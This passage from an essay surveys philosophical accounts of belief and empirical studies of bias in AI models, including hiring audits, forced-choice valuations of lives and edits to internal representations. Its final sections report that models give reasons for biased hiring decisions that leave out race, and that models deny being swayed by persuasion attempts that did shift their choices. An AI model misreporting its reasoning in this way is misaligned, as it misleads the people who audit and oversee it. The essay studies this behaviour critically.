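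For Schwitzgebel, the tendencies include conscious experiences, such as the feeling of revulsion. A system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer. But he expects people to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, so he also defines "belief*" (with an asterisk), which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that P if it:

- consistently states P, or something similar, when asked about it;
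- often does so when P is relevant to another answer;
- rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P;
- usually draws the obvious conclusions from P when they matter to its answer;
- goes on doing all this unless it receives evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron two different atomic numbers, and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. He concluded that the models of the time generally fell short of belief*, except on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Those models are now well out of date, so his list of conditions is more useful than his conclusion about them.

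A hiring model might produce the name gap and still deny, whenever asked, that Black applicants are less competent. It would fail the first and third conditions, even though its decisions resemble those of someone who holds the belief. Schwitzgebel discusses a human version of this in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet, a white philosopher, sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, but her automatic reactions, decisions and spontaneous remarks suggest that she thinks otherwise. On his theory, she is an in-between case, and it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why Beliefs Are Not Dispositional Stereotypes*, dispute that his theory handles such cases better than its rivals.

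Even Juliet's case rests on a wide range of behaviour. In an earlier draft, Schwitzgebel (2008) warned that a "racist" result on a test of implicit bias may not be enough to call someone racist in the way Juliet seems to be, although it may cast doubt on how deep the person's egalitarianism goes. A paired test of CVs also measures only one kind of response, so an auditor would need to know how a model responds to Black people in many other situations to tell whether it is even an in-between case.

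### An internal state with a content

Representational theories say that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and has the right effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set three conditions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. First, the states must have contents that we can evaluate, for example as true or false. Second, they must cause things to happen. Third, they must largely fit common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

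On this approach, a model's answers are only indirect evidence, and researchers have to look inside the model. Chalmers describes how they did this with a network trained to play the board game Othello. They first trained a "probe", a simple classifier, to identify from the network's internal activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece. The probe worked, but that alone proved little, because activity can correlate with many things the network doesn't use. Next, the researchers altered the activity so that the probe would classify a black piece on a square as white. The network then made moves that suited a white piece on that square, which is much better evidence that it represented the state of the board.

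Karvonen and Marks's experiment with the race direction has a similar structure. But race is only a concept, not a complete proposition like "there is a black piece on this square". To find a belief, researchers would have to identify a state that connects race with competence. Chalmers describes early work by Feng and colleagues, whose probes identify names and countries in a text and then detect which ones the model has connected, as in "Greg lives in Italy". A comparable probe for hiring might detect that a model has connected "unreliable" to a particular applicant. Researchers could then check whether changing only the represented race removes the connection.

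A language model's association between two words can look like a belief if it is tested in only one direction. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, although anyone who believed the tower was in Rome would have. A model that gives lower scores to Black names could have a similarly one-sided association.

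*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics and use by the model. Because prejudices are usually false, accuracy makes more sense as a test of whether researchers have found the model's general way of representing what is true than as a requirement that each belief be true. Once researchers have found that representation, they could use it to look for false beliefs about particular groups.

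A model's behaviour still matters when researchers can look inside it. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, whether an internal state is a belief, a desire or an intention depends on which of their typical functions it performs. A probe might find a state with the content "the white applicant gets the job", but researchers would have to study the state's effects to learn whether the model expects this outcome or aims at it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise separate the question of whether a model has representations from the question of whether it has dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for having representations, but this doesn't settle whether they have dispositions to act.

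Schwitzgebel thinks that representational theories assume too much about how minds work. One problem he raises in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* is that it is hard to specify which stored representations are responsible for a given behaviour. A model's rejection of an applicant could depend on thousands of small influences spread across the model, with no single state whose content is "Black applicants are less competent". A representational theorist probably could not attribute that belief to the model, whereas a dispositional theorist still could if the model had the right overall pattern of dispositions.

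### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most of these theories, some AI systems already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. In a 2023 experiment, Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its observations in a file in ordinary English. The language model then picked out the important entries, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which the agent could revise as things happened. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It spoke to every resident, invited them and used their suggestions in planning the party.

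A dispositional theorist can point out that the agent tended to act in ways that would bring about the party if its beliefs were true. For an interpretationist, the goal explains a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. The case is also strong on Fodor's theory, because the agent's file contains sentences that have clear meanings and help cause what it does.

Some theories hold that a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, which would mean that an agent without consciousness has no desires. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles they play in the best scientific theory of human cognition, so they may deny that AI systems have attitudes, because these systems work so differently from brains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to requiring consciousness. They argue that we could know that an advanced alien species had beliefs and desires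 while remaining unsure whether it was conscious.

Their argument is persuasive about the party, but it is harder to apply to the CV example. A model that receives one CV and answers "yes" or "no" has no lasting memory, makes no plans and pursues no goal over time. A hiring agent that keeps notes would be closer to the residents of Smallville. If it wrote that applicants from a certain neighbourhood tend to leave early, and then rejected later applicants from there because of that note, an auditor could read the evidence. But the agent might also treat applicants differently because of associations in the underlying language model, without writing anything about race in its notes.

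### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that the definition captures real belief. We can therefore say that a model quasi-believes something without settling whether it is conscious or whether it believes anything in the full sense.

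Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers admits in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that by this standard even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could quasi-desire to know more about its user. The term therefore does not capture whatever makes modern language models seem so different.

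If an auditor only wants to predict what a model will do, it isn't a serious problem that quasi-beliefs are easy to attribute. "The model quasi-believes that applicants with gaps in their CVs are unreliable" could be a useful summary of how it behaves. Drawing a moral conclusion from that summary takes further argument, because a quasi-judgement about someone's moral worth isn't obviously objectionable in the way that a person's judgement can be. Someone would have to show that what makes the human judgement wrong is also present in the machine.

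Careful terms may not last, either. Schwitzgebel expects people to find the asterisk in "belief*" hard to pronounce and to forget it, until it seems natural to say that robots believe things. Similarly, an accusation of "prejudice" that began as a convenient description of a model's outputs might come to sound like a finding about its mind.

### The case against attributing attitudes

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has argued that machine-learning algorithms can't be racist or sexist because they are just complex formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status". *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) points out that Domingos also thinks the human brain runs a learning algorithm, so his argument would absurdly imply that people can't be biased either. The paper suggests a more modest claim, that a general learning algorithm has no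 social bias before it encounters any data. That may be true of the procedure developers use to train a language model, but it doesn't follow for the trained model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

A better objection is that talk of attitudes misleads people. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage us to see language models as more human-like than they are, and that the temptation grows as the models get better at mimicking human language. If auditors wrote that a model "dislikes" Black applicants, readers might expect the model to be hostile to Black users too, which the audit didn't test. They might also infer that a model without this dislike is fair, although it could still disadvantage people through a rule about rare names.

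*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models. The first is that their apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations. The second is that the way the behaviour came about explains it without mental states. For example, a model might mark down Black names only because of which words tended to occur near them in its training text, so a belief seems unnecessary to explain what it does.

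Neither argument rules out attitudes altogether. Inconsistent answers on a subject count against attributing a particular belief about it to a model, but the same model can be stable on another subject. Chalmers notes that people also give many wrong answers, and that when a system gives the same wrong answer every time, this suggests a false belief. The statistical origin of a model's answers doesn't rule out attitudes either, because people also acquire prejudices from what they read and hear. A man who absorbed a stereotype from television as a child still holds it. But the statistical explanation does mean that we can't take for granted that a model has beliefs at all. When a person behaves like a bigot, we already know that the person has beliefs and need only work out which ones.

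In principle, someone could predict every answer a model gives from its internal numbers alone, without mentioning beliefs. Chalmers accepts that such predictions would often be better, but replies that they would be too complicated for people to follow and would miss general patterns that explanations based on goals and beliefs can capture. This is a good defence of attributing attitudes where there is a general pattern, but it doesn't support attributing one because of a single gap between demographic groups.

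A more radical objection is that a model's words have no meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaningful speech requires, although people can still learn from the outputs. If so, a model that writes "not a strong candidate" hasn't asserted anything about the applicant, and its words aren't direct evidence of what it thinks. The argument will convince only readers who share its view of meaning. A 2026 survey co-written by Millière traces many disputes about language models to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition, so more experiments alone are unlikely to settle these disputes.

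### Is the model playing a character?

Language models learn from the writing of millions of people who contradict one another. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a model therefore doesn't start out committed to any particular set of beliefs. The prompt narrows down what sort of author could have written it, and the model continues as that author would. A prompt that reads like a memo from a bigoted manager may get a bigoted continuation, but this doesn't prove that the model itself is bigoted.

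Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs are better described as context-dependent predictions than as psychological states, because a single prompt can reverse them. Telling a model to act as a villain, for example, reverses its quasi-beliefs at once.

The comparison with actors is limited because an actor has his own beliefs offstage, whereas a model may have no beliefs behind its characters. If it has none, we can't contrast what it pretends to believe with what it really believes. A defender of quasi-beliefs could also reply that some tendencies persist across characters, and an auditor can look for these by changing the role. The salary gaps that Keita and colleagues found appeared in both of the roles they assigned, and the gaps that Karvonen and Marks observed persisted despite instructions against bias. Such disparities are hard to attribute to one character that the prompt happened to evoke.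 But a simple association between words would also persist when the role changes, so this evidence weakens the role-play explanation without establishing a belief.

### What would hold the attitude?

When people say that "the AI" prefers white applicants, they might mean the trained model, the helpful assistant it usually plays, a single conversation, or the company that runs it. Chalmers suggests that the AI's quasi-beliefs belong to a "thread", a series of processing steps connected by the memory of one conversation. He argues that we aren't talking to the abstract model, which is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it, or to a piece of hardware, since different computers may handle successive messages in the same chat.

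*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* uses a comparison from Chalmers to answer the worry that a thread may be too insubstantial to believe anything. An online shopping cart also runs on many machines around the world, but it is a real, though virtual, object because shoppers can reliably put things in it and take them out. Congdon finds the thread plausible up to a point, but notes that some services switch models during a conversation, and that one could in principle switch at every word. He thinks that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of each generated word, which would be far too brief to have a stable profile of responses.

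Whether attitudes belong to a model or only to individual conversations affects how we interpret an audit. A paired test submits each CV separately, so each conversation contains one decision about one applicant. If only conversations have attitudes, then nothing with an attitude treats a white applicant and a Black applicant differently, and the disparity appears only when the auditor compares thousands of conversations. Still, each conversation might have the same tendency, much as a thousand clones of a biased recruiter would share a bias even if each saw only one CV.

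Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing attitudes, which a person has even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the standing ones in the weights, the numbers that training fixes. A standing prejudice would therefore depend mainly on the trained model, while the judgement that a particular applicant is unsuitable would occur in a single conversation. If a prejudice depends on a role given in the prompt, it is more natural to attribute it to the character than to the model. A comment on pauldfr's blog suggests that much talk of role play comes from looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model, when different conversations involve agents with different beliefs.

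An employer's attitudes are separate from those of the AI system it uses. If an employer keeps using a hiring model after learning that it treats Black applicants worse, we might explain this by saying that the employer doesn't care about them. The evidence for that would be in the employer's emails, budgets and decisions, and it could be true even if the model has no attitudes. A company that cares a great deal about Black applicants might also use a prejudiced model without knowing it.

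### From belief to contempt

Someone can believe that a group is less competent without feeling contempt for it. A social worker might believe that applicants from a poor district have fewer qualifications on average, and want to help them for that reason. *Am I A Racist?*, a paper about implicit bias in people, compares accounts of racism based on belief, behaviour and feeling. It argues that people whose implicit attitudes conflict with their sincere views should not count as racists on any of these accounts. If that is right about people, who clearly have minds, then a difference in how a model treats names associated with different demographic groups is a weak basis for calling the model racist.

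Biases that produce similar behaviour can have different structures. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Del Pinal and Spaulding, "Conceptual Centrality and Implicit Bias"*, describes a distinction between biases that rest on statistical associations and those that are central to how someone thinks of a group. For example, one person may associate nurses with women because most nurses are women. Another may think of caring as part of what it is to be a woman, and interpret everything else about women accordingly. Del Pinal and Spaulding conclude that we should investigate each bias separately before deciding whether it is a belief.

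Contempt involves looking down on people, and usually dismissing their interests even where ability is irrelevant, so it is more than a low estimate of their ability. To show contempt in Eidelson's sense, a model would have to take account of people's interests and then give one group's interests less weight than it thought they deserved. On some views, it would also have to feel something. The table lists what each claim about the hiring model would require.

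| Claim | Evidence for it | Simpler explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **It represents race** | A probe can read race from its activity, and altering that activity changes its decisions | It responds to something else about the names, such as their rarity |
| **It believes Black applicants are less competent** | Race affects its judgements of competence across many tasks and wordings, and it draws further conclusions from them | It has a one-sided association that affects a single task |
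| **It prefers white applicants** | It favours them even when competence is known to be equal, and finds another way to do so when one is blocked | It is acting on a belief about competence or following a role in the prompt |
| **It holds Black applicants in contempt** | It gives weight to other people's interests but discounts theirs, including where competence is irrelevant | It is imitating contemptuous writing |

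A paired test alone doesn't fully establish even the claim in the first row, and an insulting answer doesn't establish contempt. A contemptuous person might write the mocking replies that Claude 3 Opus gave to less educated users, but the model had also learned from plenty of text written that way and could have been imitating it.

### Can an AI's belief wrong someone?

If a model has beliefs about people, it might wrong them before anyone acts on its output. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) takes this idea from the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, who argue that one person can wrong another simply by holding a certain belief about them, which they call "doxastic wronging". Basu and Schroeder argue that people owe an apology exactly when they have wronged someone, and that a person who forms a prejudiced belief about someone else seems to owe one, even if nobody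 finds out.

Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery, got a 3. If a judge gives Borden a longer sentence because of her score, the sentence wrongs her. Ma and Valton ask whether the program had already wronged her by forming the belief that she was likely to reoffend. One finds it very intuitive that it had, but the other does not if nobody ever learns of the belief or acts on it.

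The claim depends on a risk score being a belief, or close to one. Ma and Valton take a belief to be whatever plays the right role in how an agent reasons and acts, and they count the predictions of risk-scoring programs among the clearest examples in AI. This standard is easy to meet. COMPAS would do badly on a test like Schwitzgebel's, because it doesn't defend its score, draw varied conclusions from it or revise it in conversation. Ma and Valton reply that little would change if we spoke of "belief-like states" instead. This is doubtful, because a thermostat also has a belief-like state about the temperature, and the intuition that beliefs can wrong people comes from cases in which one person thinks badly of another.

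It also assumes that beliefs can wrong people at all, which many philosophers deny. Ma and Valton acknowledge that Basu and Schroeder's arguments rest largely on intuitions, and that people's intuitions differ.

Finally, someone or something must have done the wrong. Ma and Valton suspect that this takes a kind of agency that present systems lack, and for now they would generally hold designers or deployers responsible. This view fits badly with the argument from apologies. If people owe apologies exactly when they have wronged someone, the same holds for programs, and programs can't owe apologies, then COMPAS did not wrong Borden. Its developer might owe her an apology for building or selling a program that treats people unfairly, but she could demand one even if the program had no beliefs.

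## Do AI systems show attitude-like bias?

A model that treats two groups differently may have something like a prejudice, or it may only have learned a narrow association between words. A prejudice should persist when the wording changes and affect more than one kind of task. The model's internal representation of the group should also help cause the behaviour, so altering that representation should change the behaviour. Researchers have looked for this kind of bias in associations that conflict with models' stated views, in choices about whose lives to save, and in models' internal activity and written reasoning.

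### Stated views and indirect tests

Language models tend to reject stereotypes when asked about them directly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a test in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" thinks the man is more likely to be a doctor. In an earlier experiment, 93% of people thought the two were equally likely to be doctors, and participants rated Person X badly. Claude and GPT-4o also rated Person X badly, and Claude mostly gave the lowest possible scores for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

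People who reject stereotypes may still be influenced by them, so psychologists also use indirect tests. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hofmann and colleagues tested language models indirectly in 2024. They showed models the same remarks in Standard American English and in African American English, then asked for adjectives to describe the speaker. The models produced more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English. But a model that had only learned how Americans stereotype these speakers would give the same answers, and the models of that time are long out of date.

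Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test. In the original, people sort names and words with two keys, and they usually respond faster when things they associate share a key. The adapted version gives a language model two names and a list of words, tells it to write one of the names after each word, and scores its choices instead of reaction times. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, −1 means every choice goes against it, and 0 means there is no overall pattern. Bai and colleagues found that models that seem unbiased when asked directly still make stereotypical choices. However, the test requires the model to assign a name to every word, and a model could choose the stereotypical name because it recognises what kind of answer the task invites.

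Oldenhof and colleagues found that people respond to the task in much this way. They studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that takes many words from migrants' languages, such as "doekoe" for money. Each of seven models had to divide 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents between two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. All seven linked Straattaal with the migrant names, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Forty Dutch speakers who took a shorter version scored 0.84. In 100 of their 160 tests, they assigned every word to the name that fit the stereotype. They had probably noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them deliberately, so even in people an indirect test may not reveal a hidden attitude.

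The models' linking of Straattaal with names like Samira and Murat also partly reflects knowledge of Dutch society, because Straattaal developed among young people in multicultural neighbourhoods. Dislike of Straattaal would be more like a prejudice. When Oldenhof and colleagues asked for ratings on a 100-point scale, Dutch participants rated it about 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch. The gap was only 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 6 points for Claude, and Claude's could be due to chance. These averages include favourable answers that the models gave when told to respond as Straattaal users, so they may understate the models' usual dislike. Still, the models reproduced the stereotype about who speaks Straattaal much more faithfully than people's low opinion of it.

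Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern in the rating task, going against the stereotype on five of the six attributes. For example, it linked Straattaal with a migration background 17.5 points less strongly than Standard Dutch. This reversal seems to come mainly from prompts telling it to answer as a Straattaal user, since its other answers were close to neutral. The same instruction led all seven models to rate Straattaal more favourably than Standard Dutch, so these ratings probably reflect the assigned role.

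The results also cast doubt on the idea that models have hidden attitudes beneath their stated ones. Among the human participants, scores on the Implicit Association Test correlated only weakly with direct ratings (0.19). The indirect and direct measures correlated more strongly across the models and roles (0.58). Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups in the prompt also increased the models' bias, whereas we'd expect it to decrease if they concealed bias when the subject was obvious. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both measures draw on the same learned associations.

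Those associations can still affect decisions. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a study of German dialects in which Bui and colleagues (2025) found that models linked dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and that these associations carried over into simulated hiring. This is some evidence that the associations generalize, at least from one task to another.

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) tested more directly for something like liking. It built networks of word associations from people, Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, then measured how pleasant the words connected with each group were. All three models portrayed some religions and ethnic groups more positively than others, and the differences between religions were larger than in people. But a group can become associated with unpleasant words because people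 write about violence against it, so a negative association is not the same as hostility.

### Actions in simulations

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared models' answers about groups with the decisions of simulated people. They had a model create 100 characters for each gender, race or political outlook studied. The model then played each character facing one of four decisions: whether to leave home before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, or whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

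In the direct test, the researchers described a person's decision and asked the model to guess the person's group, with "unknown" as an option. They tested three kinds of group in four situations, for a total of twelve cases. GPT-4o showed a significant bias in only one of the twelve when asked directly, but in eleven of the twelve simulations. The average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 8 percentage points in the direct test and 55 in the simulations. In the protest simulation, 99 of the 100 Asian characters stayed away, while every Black and Native American character joined.

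This comparison makes the contradiction look sharper than it is. The direct test allowed the answer "unknown", but the characters had to choose. The questions also differed. Someone who knows that women are somewhat more likely to evacuate can use this to predict what a female character will do, yet sensibly decline to guess the sex of a person who has evacuated.

The strongest explanation other than bias is that the model was simulating real differences between groups. Li and colleagues reviewed research on people and found six differences that several papers supported, such as women evacuating more often than men. GPT-4o's characters differed in the same direction in all six. However, none of the six concerned race and protest, where the gap was most extreme. A difference of 99 to 0 is hard to defend as realistic and looks more like a stereotype the model applied to everyone in the group.

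The results also depended on how the researchers created the characters. Before the model played a woman in the flood, for example, they asked it to describe how likely she was to evacuate and in what circumstances. When they gave GPT-4o only a name and a group, the differences by race and gender in the flood disappeared. Differences by political outlook depended less on the descriptions. The race and gender stereotypes therefore seem to have entered when the model wrote character descriptions that already addressed the decision.

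The characters' decisions also don't fit a single set of beliefs about the population. On average, 73% of the characters defined by gender evacuated, but only 39% of those defined by politics did, even though everyone with a political outlook also has a gender. The model seems to have treated whichever trait it was given as most of the character's personality.

Li and colleagues also found that newer OpenAI models showed less bias in direct answers and more in simulations. GPT-3 was biased in all twelve direct tests but only two simulations. Most of GPT-3's characters behaved alike whatever their description, so part of the increase in simulations may only mean that later models were better at playing different people. The pattern doesn't necessarily mean that later training hid prejudice instead of removing it. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) found something similar in a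 role-playing test of Gemma 2, where the identity of the character the model played affected its replies more than the identity of the person it was addressing.

### How much is a life worth?

If a model valued one group's lives less than another's, this would be closer to contempt than any association between words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer such values from models' choices. They showed models two outcomes, such as different numbers of people surviving an illness, and asked which they would prefer, requiring "A" or "B" as the answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel any tendency to choose the first one.

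They then gave every outcome a utility, a number representing how much the model seemed to value it. Since the same question can get different answers, each utility follows a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the result is 50%.

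Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each group, in which the utility of saving *N* people is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. Here *a* measures how quickly utility rises as more lives are saved, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. From these curves, they calculated how many people from one group had the same utility as one person from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life.

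These exchange rates can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose two groups have the same *a*, but *b* is 0.5 higher for the first, and each utility has a variance of 1. In a choice between one person from each group, the model would pick the first group about 64% of the time, whatever the value of *a*. But the exchange rate would be e^0.5, or about 1.6 lives to one, if *a* is 1, and e^2.5, or about 12 to one, if *a* is 0.2. A large exchange rate may therefore mostly mean that the model gives little weight to the number of people.

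Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities were robust by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and labels, rewording the request, and inserting it into long software logs. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated, so the answers were not random. But a strong correlation across a list of outcomes doesn't guarantee that the exchange rate between two particular groups stays the same. Every version also required the model to choose between outcomes.

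*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested what happens when a model can decline to rank people. It asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values everyone equally. A prejudiced person might also choose the respectable middle option, and the pattern in the forced choices still needs an explanation. But a forced choice can make a slight inclination, or even a habit of word choice, look like a ranking of human worth. Models often give neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studied preferences in general, tested 24 models and found that between 48% and 100% of stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model.

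Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, kept the forced choice but added short attempts at persuasion. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, whether to save people from one group or another, such as young or old people, or Americans or Nigerians. A typical addition was a statement that the user would prefer to save one of the groups. These additions changed the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point when the researchers repeated the original questions.

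Some attempts at persuasion had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the six old people. After a prompt in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Blandfort and colleagues also found that in 44% of the cases in which a model had shown no initial preference, it was easier to push towards one group than the other. An even split of choices can therefore conceal a bias that appears when the model is prompted to favour a group. But preferences that change this easily are hard to interpret as a settled view of what people are worth.

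Other choices are similarly unstable. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), GPT-4o and a Claude 3.5 model gave patients' drinking habits priority over their age when they had access to their earlier decisions. Without access, they put age first and favoured the younger patient. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports a more consistent but much smaller effect in dilemmas about work, family, education and citizenship. All seven models tested favoured women, by 1.8 to 4.6 points over an even split.

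### Do these preferences motivate models?

People who value some lives more than others would presumably try harder to save them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven AI models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first worked out each model's preferences by the forced-choice method. The resulting rankings were coherent, as they correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

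The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Depending on the version, the outcome was either one the model ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people of a favoured religion or nationality, or one it ranked low. Other models then judged which piece of work was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

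The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant improvement. The models could do better work, since urging them to make an effort improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund, producing worse work when the sponsor would fund something clearly harmful.

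This is good evidence that the rankings do not act as general motives. It doesn't rule out every practical effect, because a model might work equally hard for everyone and still favour one group when deciding whom to help. In a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The rankings of lives therefore only partly pass the test of generality.

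The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In its questions about countries, the model chooses which one it trusts more to be a force for good, or which it would rather see gain influence. A model could distrust a country's government and still value its citizens' lives as highly as anyone else's. The dashboard also excludes refusals, so a model's ranking could be based only on the times it agreed to choose.

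### Changing the representation of race

Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but that is only weak evidence that the activity affects its choices. Karvonen and Marks provide much stronger causal evidence. They moved hiring models' internal activity to the midpoint along the race and gender directions, and the gaps between groups shrank.

Suppose that texts about white people have an average value of 3 along the race direction, and texts about Black people have an average value of 1. The midpoint is 2, and the method sets the value to 2 whatever the text says. In mathematical terms, if **v** is the model's activity, **u** the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the new activity is

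**v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**,

where ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is the original value along the direction. Karvonen and Marks made this change at every layer of the model and for every piece of text it processed.

The edits are unlikely to have closed the gaps merely by damaging the models, which kept most of their abilities. On a test of general knowledge, two of the four edited models lost less than half a percentage point, and the worst affected lost 3.7 points. In situations where the models had shown no bias, their overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. The directions also worked on real CVs even though they came from invented scenarios, which supports the method. A cruder method, which set the value to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers.

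Even so, the direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets of texts, such as social class. The models might also have been overcorrecting for past discrimination, since the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. To test one version of this explanation, the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description of its company culture. The gaps stayed about the same size, so those phrases were not the cause, but the models could still have learned to overcorrect in training.

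The bias also depended on the prompt's wording. With Meta's description in the prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about causation but poor evidence that the bias is stable across prompts. It also covers only hiring, so it doesn't establish that the same representation produces bias in other kinds of decision.

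Another attempt to remove racial bias was less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched for directions representing race in two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Erasing these directions reduced bias by about half, but the improvement carried over poorly to prompts with a different format. The weaker result may be due to the models or the method. Either way, researchers can't assume that a representation found with one kind of prompt will explain a model's behaviour with another.

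### Reasons that leave out race

If models detected that race had affected their decisions, their reasoning might mention it. Karvonen and Marks looked for such statements in the explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave for biased hiring decisions. They searched for keywords and also used GPT-4o to check the explanations, but neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason.

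They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason before it answers. In one test, it selected Black and female candidates for interview at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when only the sign of race or gender changed. None of its reasoning about those CVs acknowledged the candidate's group.

This isn't necessarily deception, because the model saw only one version of each CV at a time and couldn't notice that another name would have produced a different answer. It may have used its reasoning to build a plausible case for a decision it was already likely to make. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on difficult problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps, than in CV screening, where a respectable justification is easy to find. Some of the 63 decisions may also have changed by chance.

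Reasoning can contain a stereotype without naming the group. In Li and colleagues' protest scenario, 80 of the 100 Asian characters cited safety or respect for authority to explain their decision, while only one of the Black characters did. Most of the Black characters talked about standing up for something or supporting their community. Each explanation sounds unobjectionable by itself, so a reader would notice the pattern only by comparing many of them.

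Blandfort and colleagues asked models whether the prompt had contained an attempt to influence their answer and whether the attempt had succeeded. They asked this after some of the decisions about whom to save and after questions from a standard test of social bias. They looked especially at cases where persuasion had significantly shifted choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. In 78% of those trials, the model correctly identified the attempt but denied that it had made any difference. DeepSeek, however, usually acknowledged that the attempt had pushed it the other way.

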